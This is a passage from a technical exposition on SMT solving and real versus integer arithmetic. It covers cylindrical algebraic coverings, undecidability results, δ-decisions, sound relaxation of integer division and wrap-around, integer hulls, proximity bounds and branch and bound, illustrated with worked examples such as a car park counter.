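The first and third constraints conflict at x = 0, and also at every other x > −1. The second and third conflict at x = −3, and also at every other x < 1. These two intervals cover the whole axis, so there is no solution. The argument uses four cells of the plane, compared with 43 in the full decomposition. According to *Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings* (England, 2022), the solver cvc5 won the non-linear real arithmetic track of the 2022 SMT Competition with an implementation of this method.

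Recent improvements make the individual steps faster to compute. Promies and colleagues replace a cell boundary of high degree with a straight line between that boundary and the failed sample. The new cell often excludes less, but the solver can compute it faster. The solver could approach the true boundary in ever smaller steps without ever reaching it, so the method uses fewer of these lines as the number of approximated cells grows. On 1,684 benchmark formulas, with a one-minute limit for each, the best variant solved 58 more than the unmodified solver, of which 30 had a solution and 28 had none. More accurate lines, such as tangents, helped less, probably because their coefficients were long fractions. The same idea made no significant difference to the covering method.

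Babatunde and colleagues try to make conflicts smaller, because a conflict with fewer constraints rules out more combinations. A solver should therefore choose the smallest set of constraints that explains every interval of a covering. Simple reduction rules settled 95.5% of the cases taken from benchmark runs, and linear programming solved each of the others in less than a millisecond. They have not yet built this into a solver, so its effect on total running time is unknown. Neither improvement changes the doubly exponential worst case, and many solvers try a fast incomplete method before the complete one.

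### Why the integers cannot be defined

Tarski's theorem is compatible with Gödel's only because the language of the reals cannot express "x is an integer", and quantifier elimination shows why. By Tarski's theorem, any formula with one free variable x is equivalent to one without quantifiers, which can only combine conditions of the form p(x) = 0 and p(x) > 0 for polynomials p. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, and its sign is constant between them. The numbers that satisfy the formula therefore form a finite union of points and intervals. The integers are infinitely many separate points, so no formula in this language defines them, and the same is true of the even numbers and the powers of 2. Gödel's method of encoding a whole run as two numbers depends on integer remainders, which the language of the reals cannot express.

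Any finite set of integers can be defined, however. The equation

x(x − 1)(x − 2)···(x − 10) = 0

means that x is an integer from 0 to 10, so the language can describe the car park with 10 spaces exactly. For a 64-bit number we can use 64 variables that satisfy b(b − 1) = 0, one for each binary digit, and define x as b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2⁶³b₆₃. This encoding is exact, but the solver may then have to search through 2⁶⁴ combinations, just as it would without the real numbers.

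### Sine, exponentials and unknown functions

Adding the condition "x is an integer" to the language makes the theory undecidable, and some functions have the same effect without mentioning integers. Sine is zero exactly at the multiples of π. The conditions

3 < p < 4, sin(p) = 0 and sin(p·x) = 0

force p to be π and x to be an integer. With one such condition for each variable, a polynomial equation has a real solution exactly when the original equation has an integer one. By the theorem of Matiyasevich and his predecessors, no algorithm can decide whether it has. With sine, even a single block of "there exists" is therefore undecidable. The argument depends on an unlimited range for x, because sine has only finitely many zeros on a bounded interval.

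Adding a symbol f for an arbitrary function also makes the full theory undecidable, as Avigad and Friedman (2014) note in *Combining decision procedures for the reals*. A verifier may use such a symbol to represent a library routine without analyzing its code. The theory becomes undecidable because a formula can force the zeros of f to be exactly the integers, by requiring that f(0) = 0, that f has no zero strictly between 0 and 1, and that f(x) = 0 exactly when f(x + 1) = 0.

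Exponentiation behaves differently. Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that if we add eˣ to addition, multiplication and order, every formula with one free variable still defines a finite union of points and intervals. So the integers remain undefinable and Gödel's argument does not apply. Tarski had asked whether this theory is decidable, and the question is still open. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved that it is decidable if a conjecture by Stephen Schanuel is true:

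if no sum of the numbers z₁, …, zₙ with rational coefficients is 0 unless all the coefficients are 0, then the list z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ contains n numbers that satisfy no common polynomial equation with rational coefficients, other than 0 = 0.

In Schanuel's conjecture, the numbers z may be complex. For z₁ = 1 and z₂ = e, the conjecture implies that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects e and e^e, but nobody has proved this. A decision procedure needs this kind of knowledge to recognise when two expressions are equal. If they differ, a program will detect this by computing enough digits, but if they are equal, it could continue forever. Schanuel's conjecture, if true, would rule out equalities that the algebraic rules do not explain.

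| Language over the real numbers | All sentences |
|---|---|
| addition and order | decidable |
| multiplication, division and order | decidable |
| eˣ, logarithm and order | decidable |
| addition, multiplication and order | decidable |
| the same with eˣ | open; decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| the same with sine | undecidable |
| the same with an arbitrary function f | undecidable |
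| the same with "x is an integer" | undecidable |
| addition, order and "x is an integer" | decidable |

Many sentences in an undecidable theory, or in one whose status is open, are easy to prove individually. Avigad and Friedman give the example that 0 < x < y implies

(1 + x²)/(2 + e^y) < (2 + y²)/(1 + e^x).

The left-hand side has the smaller numerator and the larger denominator, and both numerators and both denominators are positive. A program can find this proof by combining simple facts about sums with simple facts about products. But if such a program never multiplies out brackets, it cannot prove x² − 2x + 1 ≥ 0, which we can see by writing the left-hand side as (x − 1)².

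### Integers and reals together

An algorithm can still settle questions that include the condition "x is an integer" if the language has no multiplication of variables. Boigelot, Jodogne and Wolper give a decision procedure for this mixed theory in *An Effective Decision Procedure for Linear Arithmetic with Integer and Real Variables*. A verifier needs the theory for timed systems, where real-valued clocks run alongside integer counters.

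The two kinds of number come apart if we write each real x as a sum x_I + x_F, where x_I is an integer and 0 ≤ x_F < 1. The comparison x ≤ y then becomes

x_I < y_I, or x_I = y_I and x_F ≤ y_F.

Sums require two cases, because the fractional parts may or may not carry 1 into the integer parts. After enough rewriting, every piece of the formula is about integers alone or fractional parts alone. For instance, "x + x is an integer" becomes "x_F = 0 or x_F = 1/2". This formula defines the multiples of 1/2, an infinite set of separate points that no formula in Tarski's language can define. However, the mixed theory cannot express y = x².

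The procedure uses automata. Büchi's method for Presburger arithmetic reads integers digit by digit from the right, but the digits of a real number may go on forever, so the automaton must read from the left. To check x + y = z, it tracks z − (x + y), computed from the digits read so far and measured in units of the last place read. The remaining digits can make up for a difference of only −1, 0, 1 or 2, so the automaton tracks just these four values and rejects as soon as the difference is anything else. An automaton can also easily test whether a number is an integer. In base 10, the digits after the point must be all 0 or all 9, because 4.999… is another way to write 5.

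However, automata that read infinite strings are difficult to work with. To handle "for all", a program has to turn an automaton into one that accepts exactly the strings the original rejects. The general algorithms for this are complicated and can turn n states into 2^O(n log n). Boigelot and colleagues proved that formulas of the mixed theory need only *weak* automata, in which every run ends up in a group of states that are either all accepting or all rejecting. For these, a simpler construction works, with a bound of 2^O(n), and each automaton has a unique smallest form that a program can compute quickly. The LASH toolset implements this approach. The reals were initially a surprise because they are harder than the integers for automata but easier for most other methods, and the theorem removes most of that extra difficulty.

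### Answers up to a tolerance

Physical systems often involve sines or exponentials, for which no complete procedure is available, but the user may be willing to accept a small error δ > 0 to get an answer. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke developed a general theory of such *δ-decisions* in 2012. It applies to "there exists" formulas whose variables have bounded ranges, and these formulas can contain any function that a computer can approximate as closely as required.

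The *δ-weakening* of a formula relaxes every constraint by δ, so that f ≥ 0 becomes f ≥ −δ and f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ. A δ-complete procedure always stops with one of two answers:

- "unsatisfiable", which means that the original formula has no solution;
- "δ-satisfiable", which means that the weakened formula has a solution.

Both answers are correct when the weakened formula has a solution but the original has none. The problem is solvable because the procedure may give either answer in that case.

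If the formula describes a violation of a safety property, the answer "unsatisfiable" proves that there is no violation, with no tolerance involved. The answer "δ-satisfiable" means only that the system violates the property or would do so if each constraint were changed by at most δ. Treating "δ-satisfiable" as "unsafe" can therefore produce false alarms but cannot miss a violation.

The usual procedure divides the range of the variables into boxes and computes bounds on each function over each box. It discards a box if the bounds show that some constraint fails everywhere in it. If the bounds show that the whole box satisfies the weakened formula, the procedure stops and returns "δ-satisfiable". Otherwise it splits the box and repeats these checks. The procedure must end because a continuous function on a bounded range hardly varies over a small enough box.

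For the circle and the line, with x and y between −1 and 1, the bounds remove every box before the sides get shorter than 1/16. For example, they remove the box with both variables between 3/4 and 1 because x² + y² is at least 9/8 there. The tolerance δ has to be small enough to rule out the answer "δ-satisfiable". With δ = 0.1, the weakened conditions are x² + y² < 1.1 and x + y > 1.4, and x = y = 0.72 satisfies both, so "δ-satisfiable" would be a correct answer. Below a δ of about 0.05, the weakened formula has no solution, and only "unsatisfiable" is correct.

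Some formulas have no such threshold. The condition x² < 0 has no solution, but x = 0 satisfies x² < δ for every positive δ, so a δ-complete procedure may answer "δ-satisfiable" however small we make the tolerance. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition can establish that the condition has no solution by checking three cells.

Tolerances are also useful for polynomials, where exact methods exist but may be too slow. Promies and colleagues mention ksmt, a δ-complete method that separates linear constraints from non-linear ones and works mainly with the linear ones. When a proposed solution violates a non-linear constraint, ksmt approximates the function near that point with linear functions and uses them to exclude a whole neighbourhood of the point.

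## When an answer over the reals settles a question over the integers

If a formula has no quantifiers other than "for all" and is true over the reals, it is also true over the integers, so a solver for real arithmetic can prove that programs with integer variables are safe. For other formulas, or for operations such as integer division that work differently on integers, the answer over the reals can be wrong for the integers.

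### The basic rule

Suppose that the formula

for all x₁, …, xₙ: P(x₁, …, xₙ)

is true over the reals, where P has no quantifiers and compares expressions made of variables, integers, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Pick any integers a₁, …, aₙ. They are also real numbers, so P(a₁, …, aₙ) is true. Integers have the same sums, differences, products and order in both number systems, so it doesn't matter in which of them we evaluate P. Since P is true for every choice of integers, the formula is true over the integers.

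An integer solution of P is also a real solution, so if P has no real solution, it has no integer solution either. Verifiers mostly use the rule in this form. They run a solver to search for real numbers that violate the property, and if there are none, no integers violate it either.

The proof needs only that the integers are part of the reals and that the three operations always give integers when applied to integers. Logicians call such a part a *substructure*. Jerzy Łoś and Tarski proved a converse in the 1950s. If a sentence is always true in the substructures of any structure where it is true, then it is equivalent to a sentence with only "for all" quantifiers, all at the front. A sentence of another form, such as "for every x there is a y greater than x", can still be true over both the integers and the reals, but we cannot tell this from its form.

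The rule does not work in the opposite direction. "Every x is at most 0 or at least 1" is true over the integers but false over the reals, where x can be 1/2. A solver for the reals would reject the claim and report a spurious counterexample.

A claim that is true over the reals but false over the integers is worse, and this can happen when a "there is" follows a "for all". For example, "every x is twice some y" is true over the reals, because y can be x/2, but false over the integers, because no integer y works for x = 1. The proof of the basic rule fails here because the y that exists for an integer x need not be an integer.

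### Why most safety properties have the right form

An invariance argument for a safety property relies on a condition I, called an *inductive invariant*, and a verifier has to check three formulas about it:

- for all s: if s is a starting state, then I(s);
- for all s and s′: if I(s) and a step leads from s to s′, then I(s′);
- for all s: if I(s), then s is not a bad state.

All three use only "for all". Inputs from users or sensors fit the same pattern, because the property should hold for all of them.

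The description of a step can contain a "there is". For example, a step made of two instructions leads from s to s′ when there is an intermediate state t such that the first instruction leads from s to t and the second from t to s′. But this "there is" is in the "if" part of the formula, and "if there is a t with A(t), then B" means the same as "for all t, if A(t), then B". Monniaux (2010) describes blocks of code this way in *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Template Numerical Constraints*, and his condition for a sound analysis has no alternation of quantifiers.

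The exception is an invariant that itself contains a "there is". Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and adds 1 at each step, and the proposed invariant is "x is even", written as "there is a k with x = 2k". This remains a "there is" in the "then" part of the formula, so a solver working over the reals can use any real k. Every real number is twice some real number, so the solver would confirm the invariant even though x is 1 after the first step.

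If the program adds 2 at each step, the invariant is true, and we can prove it safely over the reals by adding a variable k that starts at 0 and grows by 1 whenever x grows by 2. The invariant then becomes x = 2k, which has no quantifier, so the basic rule applies. For the program that adds 1, x = 2k would fail at the first step, as it should.

### Controllers that must answer their environment

Some tools try to construct a program instead of checking one. They ask whether any controller can satisfy a specification whatever its environment does. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, give an example where the answer depends on the number system. In each round the environment chooses x and then the controller chooses y, under two requirements:

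- if x < 2, then y > 1 in the next round;
- if x ≥ 2, then y < x in the same round.

With integers, the environment can defeat every controller by choosing 0 and then 2, because y would have to be greater than 1 and less than 2 in the second round. With real numbers, the controller can always choose 1.5. A tool that worked over the reals would therefore wrongly report that an integer controller exists. If the second requirement is y ≤ x instead, always choosing 2 works in both number systems.

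The question has the form "for every x₁ there is a y₁ such that for every x₂ there is a y₂ …", and neither a yes nor a no over the reals settles it over the integers, because real numbers give both the controller and the environment extra moves. The controller's extra moves can make an impossible task possible, as 1.5 did, and the environment's can make a possible task impossible. For example, suppose the controller must answer 0 when x ≤ 0 and 1 when x ≥ 1, and loses if neither condition holds. It always succeeds over the integers, but over the reals the environment wins by choosing x = 1/2.

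A verifier can still relax the environment's variables to the reals if the controller's variables remain integers, because a controller that answers every real move with an integer also answers every integer move. In the modified example, a controller that always chooses 2 passes this test. The solver then has to handle integers and reals together, which is decidable as long as variables are not multiplied together.

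Rodríguez and Sánchez avoid the problem by working in the intended number system from the start. Their method represents each condition, such as y > 1, by a variable that is true or false. It then uses an SMT solver to find which combinations of these values the controller can bring about. The solver queries have the form "there is an x such that for all y", and such queries are decidable both for integers with addition and for reals with multiplication.

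### Relaxing an operation and replacing it

The basic rule assumes that an operation on integers gives the same result in both number systems, but division does not. In C and many other languages, 3/2 is 1 because integer division drops the remainder, whereas over the reals it is 1.5. A verifier that works over the reals must therefore describe integer division in other terms, and that description may be sound or unsound.

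The sound way is to *relax* the operation, which means to allow every result that the program can produce and perhaps some others. If x is not negative and q is the result of dividing x by 2, then

x − 1 ≤ 2q ≤ x.

The relaxation lets q be any real number within these bounds. For x = 3, q can be anything from 1 to 1.5, which includes the program's result, 1.

Replacing integer division with exact division, q = x/2, is unsound. For x = 3, it gives only q = 1.5 and excludes the program's actual result, 1. A solver can then prove that 2·(x/2) = x for all x, which is true of exact division but false of the program, which computes 2·1 = 2 for x = 3. The relaxed operation requires only that x − 1 ≤ 2q ≤ x, so the solver can refute 2q = x with x = 3 and q = 1, and it can still prove the weaker claim that 2q ≤ x.

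Ben-Amram and Genaim (2013), in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops*, relax the C assignment x = (2*x+1)/5 in the same way. If x′ is the new value, their constraints are

2x − 3 ≤ 5x′ ≤ 2x + 1,

because division by 5 drops a remainder of at most 4. For x = 4, x′ can be anything from 1 to 1.8, and the program computes 1. The bounds on x′ are always 4/5 apart, so for an integer x exactly one integer lies between them, namely the program's result. The constraints therefore describe the operation exactly if x and x′ are integers, and any imprecision comes from letting them be real.

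These bounds are correct only because 2x + 1 is positive in the loop that Ben-Amram and Genaim consider. In C, −3/2 is −1 because division rounds towards zero. The bounds for halving a non-negative number would allow only values from −2 to −1.5, so a relaxation that used them here would exclude the correct result and be as unsound as a replacement.

Other operations can be relaxed much more. To handle a product z = x·y, Monniaux first finds numbers c and d with c ≤ y ≤ d. The product then lies between c·x and d·x, in this order if x ≥ 0 and in the opposite order if x < 0, so the solver never has to multiply two variables. In a more drastic example he removes all numbers from a program and lets the test "x < y" come out either way. The simplified program can do everything that the original can, so a proof that it is safe also covers the original, but it is too crude to prove anything that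 depends on the values of x and y. (Rounding in a neural network calls for the same choice between relaxing and replacing.)

Arithmetic that wraps around, where x + 1 > x fails for the largest value, needs similar care. With 8 bits, for example, adding 1 to 255 gives 0. A verifier that writes the result as y = x + 1 has replaced the machine's addition. To relax it instead, we can write

y = x + 1 − 256k, with 0 ≤ x ≤ 255, 0 ≤ y ≤ 255 and 0 ≤ k ≤ 1.

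In the machine, k is 1 if the addition wraps around and 0 if it doesn't. If k can be any real number from 0 to 1, then y can be any number from 0 to x + 1, up to the limit of 255. A solver now finds violations of y > x. One is genuine (x = 255, y = 0), but others are spurious (such as x = 10, y = 5). For the car park with 10 spaces, the relaxation is precise enough, because the program adds 1 only if x ≤ 9, and y ≤ x + 1 then gives y ≤ 10.

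We can also prove that no addition in the program ever wraps around. This is itself a safety property, and once we prove it, ordinary addition gives the same results as the machine's. In a car park with N ≤ 255 spaces, the program adds 1 only if x < N, so the result is at most 255.

### Tightening inequalities

Even a sound relaxation can be too imprecise to prove a true property. The simplest example is the equation

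2x − 2y = 1.

The equation 2x − 2y = 1 has a line of real solutions, including x = 1/2 and y = 0, but no integer solutions, because the left-hand side is even whenever x and y are integers. If a program stores two even numbers 2x and 2y, and the property is that 2x never exceeds 2y by exactly 1, a check over the reals may report a violation that cannot occur.

*Tightening* replaces an inequality with a stronger one that has the same integer solutions. If a and b are integers, a < b means the same as a ≤ b − 1. Monniaux rewrites strict inequalities this way, then treats all integers as reals. For the car park, "if x < 10, then x + 1 ≤ 10" becomes "if x ≤ 9, then x + 1 ≤ 10", which is true over the reals because the barrier no longer lifts at values such as 9.5.

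The other branch of the program must also be tightened, from x > 9 to x ≥ 10, because x > 9 would again allow the numbers between 9 and 10. With both branches tightened, the program has no next step at x = 9.5, and Monniaux's analysis ignores any run that gets there. This loses no actual run as long as both sides of the inequality are integers. If x were a measured temperature, tightening would be unsound because x could be 9.5 degrees.

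We can tighten the constraints further by dividing by common factors and rounding the bounds. The equation 2x − 2y = 1 is equivalent to the inequalities 2x − 2y ≤ 1 and 2x − 2y ≥ 1. Dividing by 2 gives x − y ≤ 1/2 and x − y ≥ 1/2. Since x − y is an integer, we can round these bounds to x − y ≤ 0 and x − y ≥ 1, which no real numbers satisfy together. A solver for the reals can then prove that the equation has no integer solution.

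Relaxation can also give simpler answers than an exact method. In one of Monniaux's examples, a variable i starts at 0 and a loop adds a to it as long as i ≤ m. He asked for which a and m the variable stays within some finite interval. It does so exactly when a is not negative, so that i stays at 0 or grows until it passes m, or when m is negative, so that the loop never starts. Quantifier elimination for Presburger arithmetic, run in Redlog, returned a formula more than a page long, while the relaxation with tightened inequalities immediately gave "a ≥ 0 or m ≤ −1". This is one small example, run with the software of its time, but it shows that an exact procedure can return a correct answer that is hardly usable.

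The question in that example was whether there are bounds l and u such that, for all i between them, the next value is between them too. Because the question starts with "there are", the basic rule does not cover it directly, but the answer over the reals is still safe to use. An interval that works for all real values of i also works for all integer values, and if l and u are not integers, we can round them inwards without losing any integers from the interval.

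### Regions that equal their integer hull

Tightening each inequality separately is not always enough. Ben-Amram and Genaim use the region

y ≤ x and x + y ≥ 1

as an example. Both inequalities already have integer bounds and no common factors, but the region has a corner at (1/2, 1/2). Adding the inequalities gives 2x ≥ 1, so every integer point of the region satisfies x ≥ 1. If we add this as a third inequality, it cuts off the corner, and the new corners are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The result is the *integer hull* of the region, which is the smallest convex set that contains all its integer points.

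If a region equals its integer hull, the relaxation is exact for any claim that is a single linear inequality. Suppose a linear expression is at most d at every integer point of the region. Every other point of the hull is a weighted average of integer points, and the expression's value there is the same weighted average of its values at those points, so it is also at most d. The relaxation is also exact for deciding whether the region contains any integer points, because the hull is empty if there are none. For example, the line 2x − 2y = 1 contains no integer points, so its hull is empty.

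The averaging argument does not work for claims that contain "or". The interval from 0 to 1 equals its integer hull, and both its integers satisfy "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1", but 1/2 does not.

Computing the hull is easy for regions with two variables. Harvey published an algorithm in 1999 that takes time proportional to m·log A, where m is the number of inequalities and A is the largest coefficient. The algorithm also works for larger systems that split into independent pairs of variables.

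With three variables that interact, simple methods can already miss part of the hull. Take the constraints

x + y ≤ 2, x + z ≤ 3 and y + z ≤ 4.

Program analysis often uses inequalities of this type, which contain at most two variables, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1. The standard method adds pairs of inequalities and rounds the bounds of any new ones of the same type. With two variables this always produces the hull, and Ben-Amram and Genaim report that it often does with more. In this example it changes nothing, but adding all three inequalities gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≤ 9, so integers must satisfy x + y + z ≤ 4. The real point (1/2, 3/2, 5/2) violates this inequality, with a sum of 4.5. The standard method cannot find the inequality because it contains three variables.

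The hull can also be too complicated to write down. Suppose we want to divide 20 people into pairs, where some may remain alone. We use one variable for each of the 190 possible pairs, which is 1 if we choose that pair and 0 otherwise. No variable may be negative, and the variables for any two pairs that share a person may sum to at most 1. This makes 3,610 inequalities. By a formula that Ben-Amram and Genaim cite, describing the integer hull takes at least 524,478, and the number roughly doubles with each additional person. Solvers therefore usually add only the inequalities they need for the question at hand, called cutting planes.

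### Total unimodularity and difference constraints

Some systems of inequalities define a region that already equals its integer hull, so no inequalities need to be added. This holds when the bounds are integers and the coefficient matrix is *totally unimodular*, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1.

A corner of a region with n variables is the solution of n of the inequalities taken as equations. By Cramer's rule, each coordinate is an integer divided by the determinant of these equations. If the determinant is 1 or −1, the coordinates are integers. The corner (1/2, 1/2) in the earlier example comes from the equations x − y = 0 and x + y = 1, whose determinant is 2.

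Ben-Amram and Genaim mention *difference constraints*, which have the form x − y ≤ d, as an important example. The system may also contain constant bounds on single variables. These constraints can express that one task starts at least five minutes after another, or that a counter stays below a limit. The bounds have to be integers, but if the variables are integers, we can round fractional bounds down.

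Difference constraints also have a direct proof that needs no determinants. Rounding every variable in a real solution down to the nearest integer gives an integer solution, because every constraint remains true. If x ≤ y + d, then ⌊x⌋ ≤ ⌊y + d⌋ = ⌊y⌋ + d.

The argument also works for difference constraints combined with "and", "or" and "not". Over the integers, the negation of x − y ≤ d is y − x ≤ −d − 1, which is another difference constraint. So after tightening, such a combination has an integer solution exactly when it has a real one. The claim "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1" can now be proved over the reals, because a violation would have to satisfy both x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0, which no real number does.

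The car-park property for every size N is of this kind. A violation would have to satisfy x ≤ N − 1 and x + 1 ≥ N + 1, and no real numbers satisfy both. So a solver for the reals can prove the property for car parks of every size, just as Cooper's method did over the integers.

### How far apart the real and integer answers can be

When the relaxation is not exact, we can sometimes limit its error. Suppose we want to find the largest value a variable can take under some linear constraints. The maximum over the reals is at least as large as the maximum over the integers, so if the real maximum is within the permitted range, the property holds. A *proximity bound* limits the distance between the optimal real solution and the nearest optimal integer solution.

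As an example, suppose that we want to pay 1001 exactly with coins of 5 and 4, using as many coins of 5 as possible:

5x + 4y = 1001, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Over the reals, the best solution is x = 200.2 and y = 0. Over the integers, 4y must leave remainder 1 when divided by 5, and the smallest such y is 4. Then 5x = 985, so x = 197. The two solutions differ by 3.2 in x and by 4 in y. For an amount of 1,000,001, the differences would be the same.

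In *Sharp Proximity Bounds for Integer Programs with Few Rows*, Kuhlmann and Xu (2026) studied systems of one or two equations whose variables cannot be negative. They proved that for every best real solution at a corner, some best integer solution differs from it by at most Δ − 1 in each variable. Ignoring signs, Δ is the largest coefficient when there is one equation, and the largest determinant of any two columns of coefficients when there are two. (The coefficients, or the determinants, must have no common factor, but one can always rewrite the system to meet this condition.) In the coin example, Δ is 5 and y differs by 4, so the bound cannot be improved. If Δ is 1, the difference is 0 and the relaxation is exact.

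*A parameterized linear formulation of the integer hull* (2025) points out that all such bounds require an integer solution to exist. No combination of these coins makes 11, although 2.2 coins of 5 would if fractional coins were allowed. Similarly, the equation 2x − 2y = 1 has real solutions but no integer solutions.

If an integer solution exists, a proximity bound can show that a violation over the reals implies one over the integers. Suppose the property in the coin example is x ≤ 190. The real maximum is 200.2, so by the bound the integer maximum is at least 196.2, and the property is false, even though we have not found a particular integer violation. If the property is x ≤ 198, the bound does not decide it, but only x = 199 and x = 200 remain to be tested. These leave 6 and 1 respectively, and neither amount can be paid with coins of 4, so the property holds.

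For larger systems the known bounds are weaker. William Cook, Bert Gerards, Alexander Schrijver and Éva Tardos showed in 1986 that for linear inequalities with n variables, the difference in each variable is at most nΔ, where Δ is now the largest determinant of any square part of the table. *Proximity in Concave Integer Quadratic Programming* (2020) shows that this bound is essentially the best possible in general. But Celaya, Kuhlmann and colleagues proved in *Improving the Cook et al. Proximity Bound Given Integral Valued Constraints* (2021) that nΔ/2 is enough for two or more variables if the bounds in the inequalities are integers.

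For systems of three or more equations, nobody knows whether Δ − 1 is always enough. Kuhlmann and Xu mention that computer searches have confirmed it in one small case with three equations. *Optimal Proximity Bound and Product Function Estimates in Integer Linear Programming* (2026) bounds the straight-line distance, rather than the difference in each variable, for any number of equations. The bound is √det(AAᵀ) − 1, where A is the table of coefficients, and the paper shows that it is asymptotically tight. For the coins, the bound is √(5² + 4²) − 1, or about 5.40, and the actual distance is about 5.12.

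In practice, Δ can be enormous. With ten variables and coefficients up to 10, the general estimate in *A parameterized linear formulation of the integer hull* allows determinants as large as 10²⁰. A margin of that size would be useless for verifying properties of a 64-bit counter.

### Finite ranges as polynomial equations

We can make the relaxation exact for formulas of any form by using a polynomial equation such as x(x − 1) = 0 to restrict each real variable to a finite set of integers. We write "for every x with x(x − 1) = 0" instead of "for every x", and restrict "there is" in the same way. Every variable then ranges over the same numbers in both systems, so the formula is true over the reals exactly when it is true over the integers, however often its quantifiers alternate.

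This also works for controllers. Suppose that the environment and the controller in the example of Rodríguez and Sánchez may choose only integers from 0 to 3. The condition

y(y − 1)(y − 2)(y − 3) = 0

excludes 1.5, and with the same condition on x, a solver for the reals gives the correct answer that no controller can succeed.

Sometimes restricting a single variable is enough. In the 8-bit addition y = x + 1 − 256k, we can add the constraint k(k − 1) = 0 and leave x and y as real numbers. If k is 0, then y = x + 1, which requires x ≤ 254. If k is 1, then y = x − 255, and since y cannot be negative, x must be 255 and y must be 0. This eliminates the spurious violations of y > x and leaves only the genuine one.

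The disadvantage is that these equations contain products. A linear solver can easily handle the interval from 0 to 1, which is the integer hull of the values 0 and 1, but that interval also contains non-integers such as 1/2.

| Form of the question | What transfers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| only "for all" | true over the reals implies true over the integers | the operations give the same results on integers |
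| only "there is" | no real solution implies no integer solution | the operations give the same results on integers |
| "for all … there is …" | nothing in general; true implies true if only the "for all" variables become real | the "there is" variables remain integers |
| "for all", with integer division or wrap-around | true over the reals implies true for the program | the relaxed operation allows every result that the program can produce |
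| one linear inequality, for all points of a region | true and false, in both directions | the region equals its integer hull |
| a combination of difference constraints, only "for all" or only "there is" | true and false, in both directions | all inequalities are tightened and all bounds are integers |
| largest value of a variable under linear constraints | the real maximum is an upper limit, and the integer maximum lies within a known distance | an integer solution exists and the maximum is finite |
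| any form, with finite ranges | true and false, in both directions | a polynomial equation restricts every variable to its range |

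## How solvers remove real solutions that are not integers

When the real relaxation of a query has a fractional solution, the query may still have no integer solution. An SMT solver then adds constraints that exclude the fractional solution but no integer solution, and solves the relaxation again. It repeats this until it finds an integer solution, no real solution remains, or time runs out.

### One query from start to finish

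Suppose that a program divides a 12-metre wall of the car park into x motorcycle bays of 2 metres and y car bays of 3 metres, with no space left over. We want to prove that x and y are never equal and that x is at most 6. A violation would be a pair of integers with

2x + 3y = 12, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, and (x ≥ 7 or x = y).

The SAT solver is the part of the solver that proposes which constraints should hold, and it treats each comparison as simply true or false. Here, x ≥ 7 or x = y must hold, and we assume the SAT solver tries x ≥ 7 first. It then passes the arithmetic part a list of constraints without any "or".

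The arithmetic part solves the real relaxation by the simplex method, usually in a version that Bruno Dutertre and Leonardo de Moura published in 2006. It gives each sum a name, here s = 2x + 3y and d = x − y, so that every constraint becomes a limit on a single variable. It then repairs one violated limit at a time. With x = 7 and y = 0, s is 14 but should be 12. Lowering s requires lowering x or y, but both are already at their lower limits. So there is no real solution, and the conflict consists of the limits s ≤ 12, x ≥ 7 and y ≥ 0, which prevented the repair. The SAT solver records that these three cannot hold together and tries x = y instead.

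Now d has to be 0. Starting from x = y = 0, the simplex method raises x to 6, which gives s = 12 but d = 6. It then raises y and lowers x, keeping s at 12, until d is 0. This gives x = y = 2.4.

*A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) describes the usual scheme for linear constraints. The solver is finished if the relaxation has no solution or if the solution it finds consists of integers. With 2.4 neither is the case, so the solver adds the constraint

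x ≤ 2 or x ≥ 3,

which is true for every integer but false for 2.4. The arithmetic part can examine both cases itself, or it can give the new "or" to the SAT solver as a *learned clause*, which lets the SAT solver combine it with other recorded conflicts. Both cases fail here. If x = y and x ≤ 2, then s is at most 10, and if x = y and x ≥ 3, then s is at least 15. No case remains, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

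### Branch and bound

Splitting a problem at a fractional value in this way is known as *branch and bound*. If every variable has a finite range, the splitting must end, but otherwise it can go on forever. Take

1 ≤ 3x − 3y ≤ 2.

The simplex method may return x = 1/3 and y = 0, so the solver splits on x. The search in the case x ≤ 0 can go as follows:

- With x ≤ 0, a real solution is (0, −1/3), so the solver splits on y.
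- The case y ≥ 0 has no solution, but y ≤ −1 has (−2/3, −1), so the solver splits on x.
- The case x ≥ 0 has no solution, but x ≤ −1 has (−1, −4/3).

The last solution is (0, −1/3) with 1 subtracted from both coordinates, so the same steps repeat forever. The case x ≥ 1 repeats in the same way, but with increasing coordinates. The real solutions form a strip between two parallel lines. The strip contains no integer points, but it extends beyond every bound the solver can place on x or y.

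Tightening settles the question at once. Dividing by 3 and rounding the limits gives 1 ≤ x − y ≤ 0, which is impossible.

*A Reduction from Unbounded Linear Mixed Arithmetic Problems into Bounded Problems* (2018) explains which systems cause this trouble. A direction is bounded if the corresponding sum of variables has both a lower and an upper limit in the region. If all directions are bounded, branch and bound works, and if none are, the system always has an integer solution. The difficult systems have both bounded and unbounded directions. In the strip, x − y lies between 1/3 and 2/3, but x + y can take any value. The paper transforms such systems into bounded ones. For the strip, it is enough to replace x − y with an integer variable d, which gives 1 ≤ 3d ≤ 2. One split, into d ≤ 0 and d ≥ 1, then shows that there is no integer solution.

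In theory, a solver could bound any linear system, because a system with an integer solution always has one of limited size. But a limit that Christos Papadimitriou published in 1981 exceeds 10⁴² for ten equations with numbers up to 10. According to *Linear Integer Arithmetic Revisited* (2015), branch and bound cannot search such a large space in reasonable time for many practical problems. Even within the range of a 64-bit integer, the search of the strip described above would need more than 2⁶⁴ splits.

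Jovanović and de Moura designed a different method, CUTSAT, which applies the solver's conflict learning directly to integer inequalities. *Linear Integer Arithmetic Revisited* gives three examples where CUTSAT also runs forever, and adds rules that guarantee it stops. The resulting algorithm is far more complicated than branch and bound.

### Cutting planes

Suppose that a program controls three processes and allows no two of them to be active together. Let x, y and z be 1 for an active process and 0 for an inactive one. The limits are

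x + y ≤ 1, x + z ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1.

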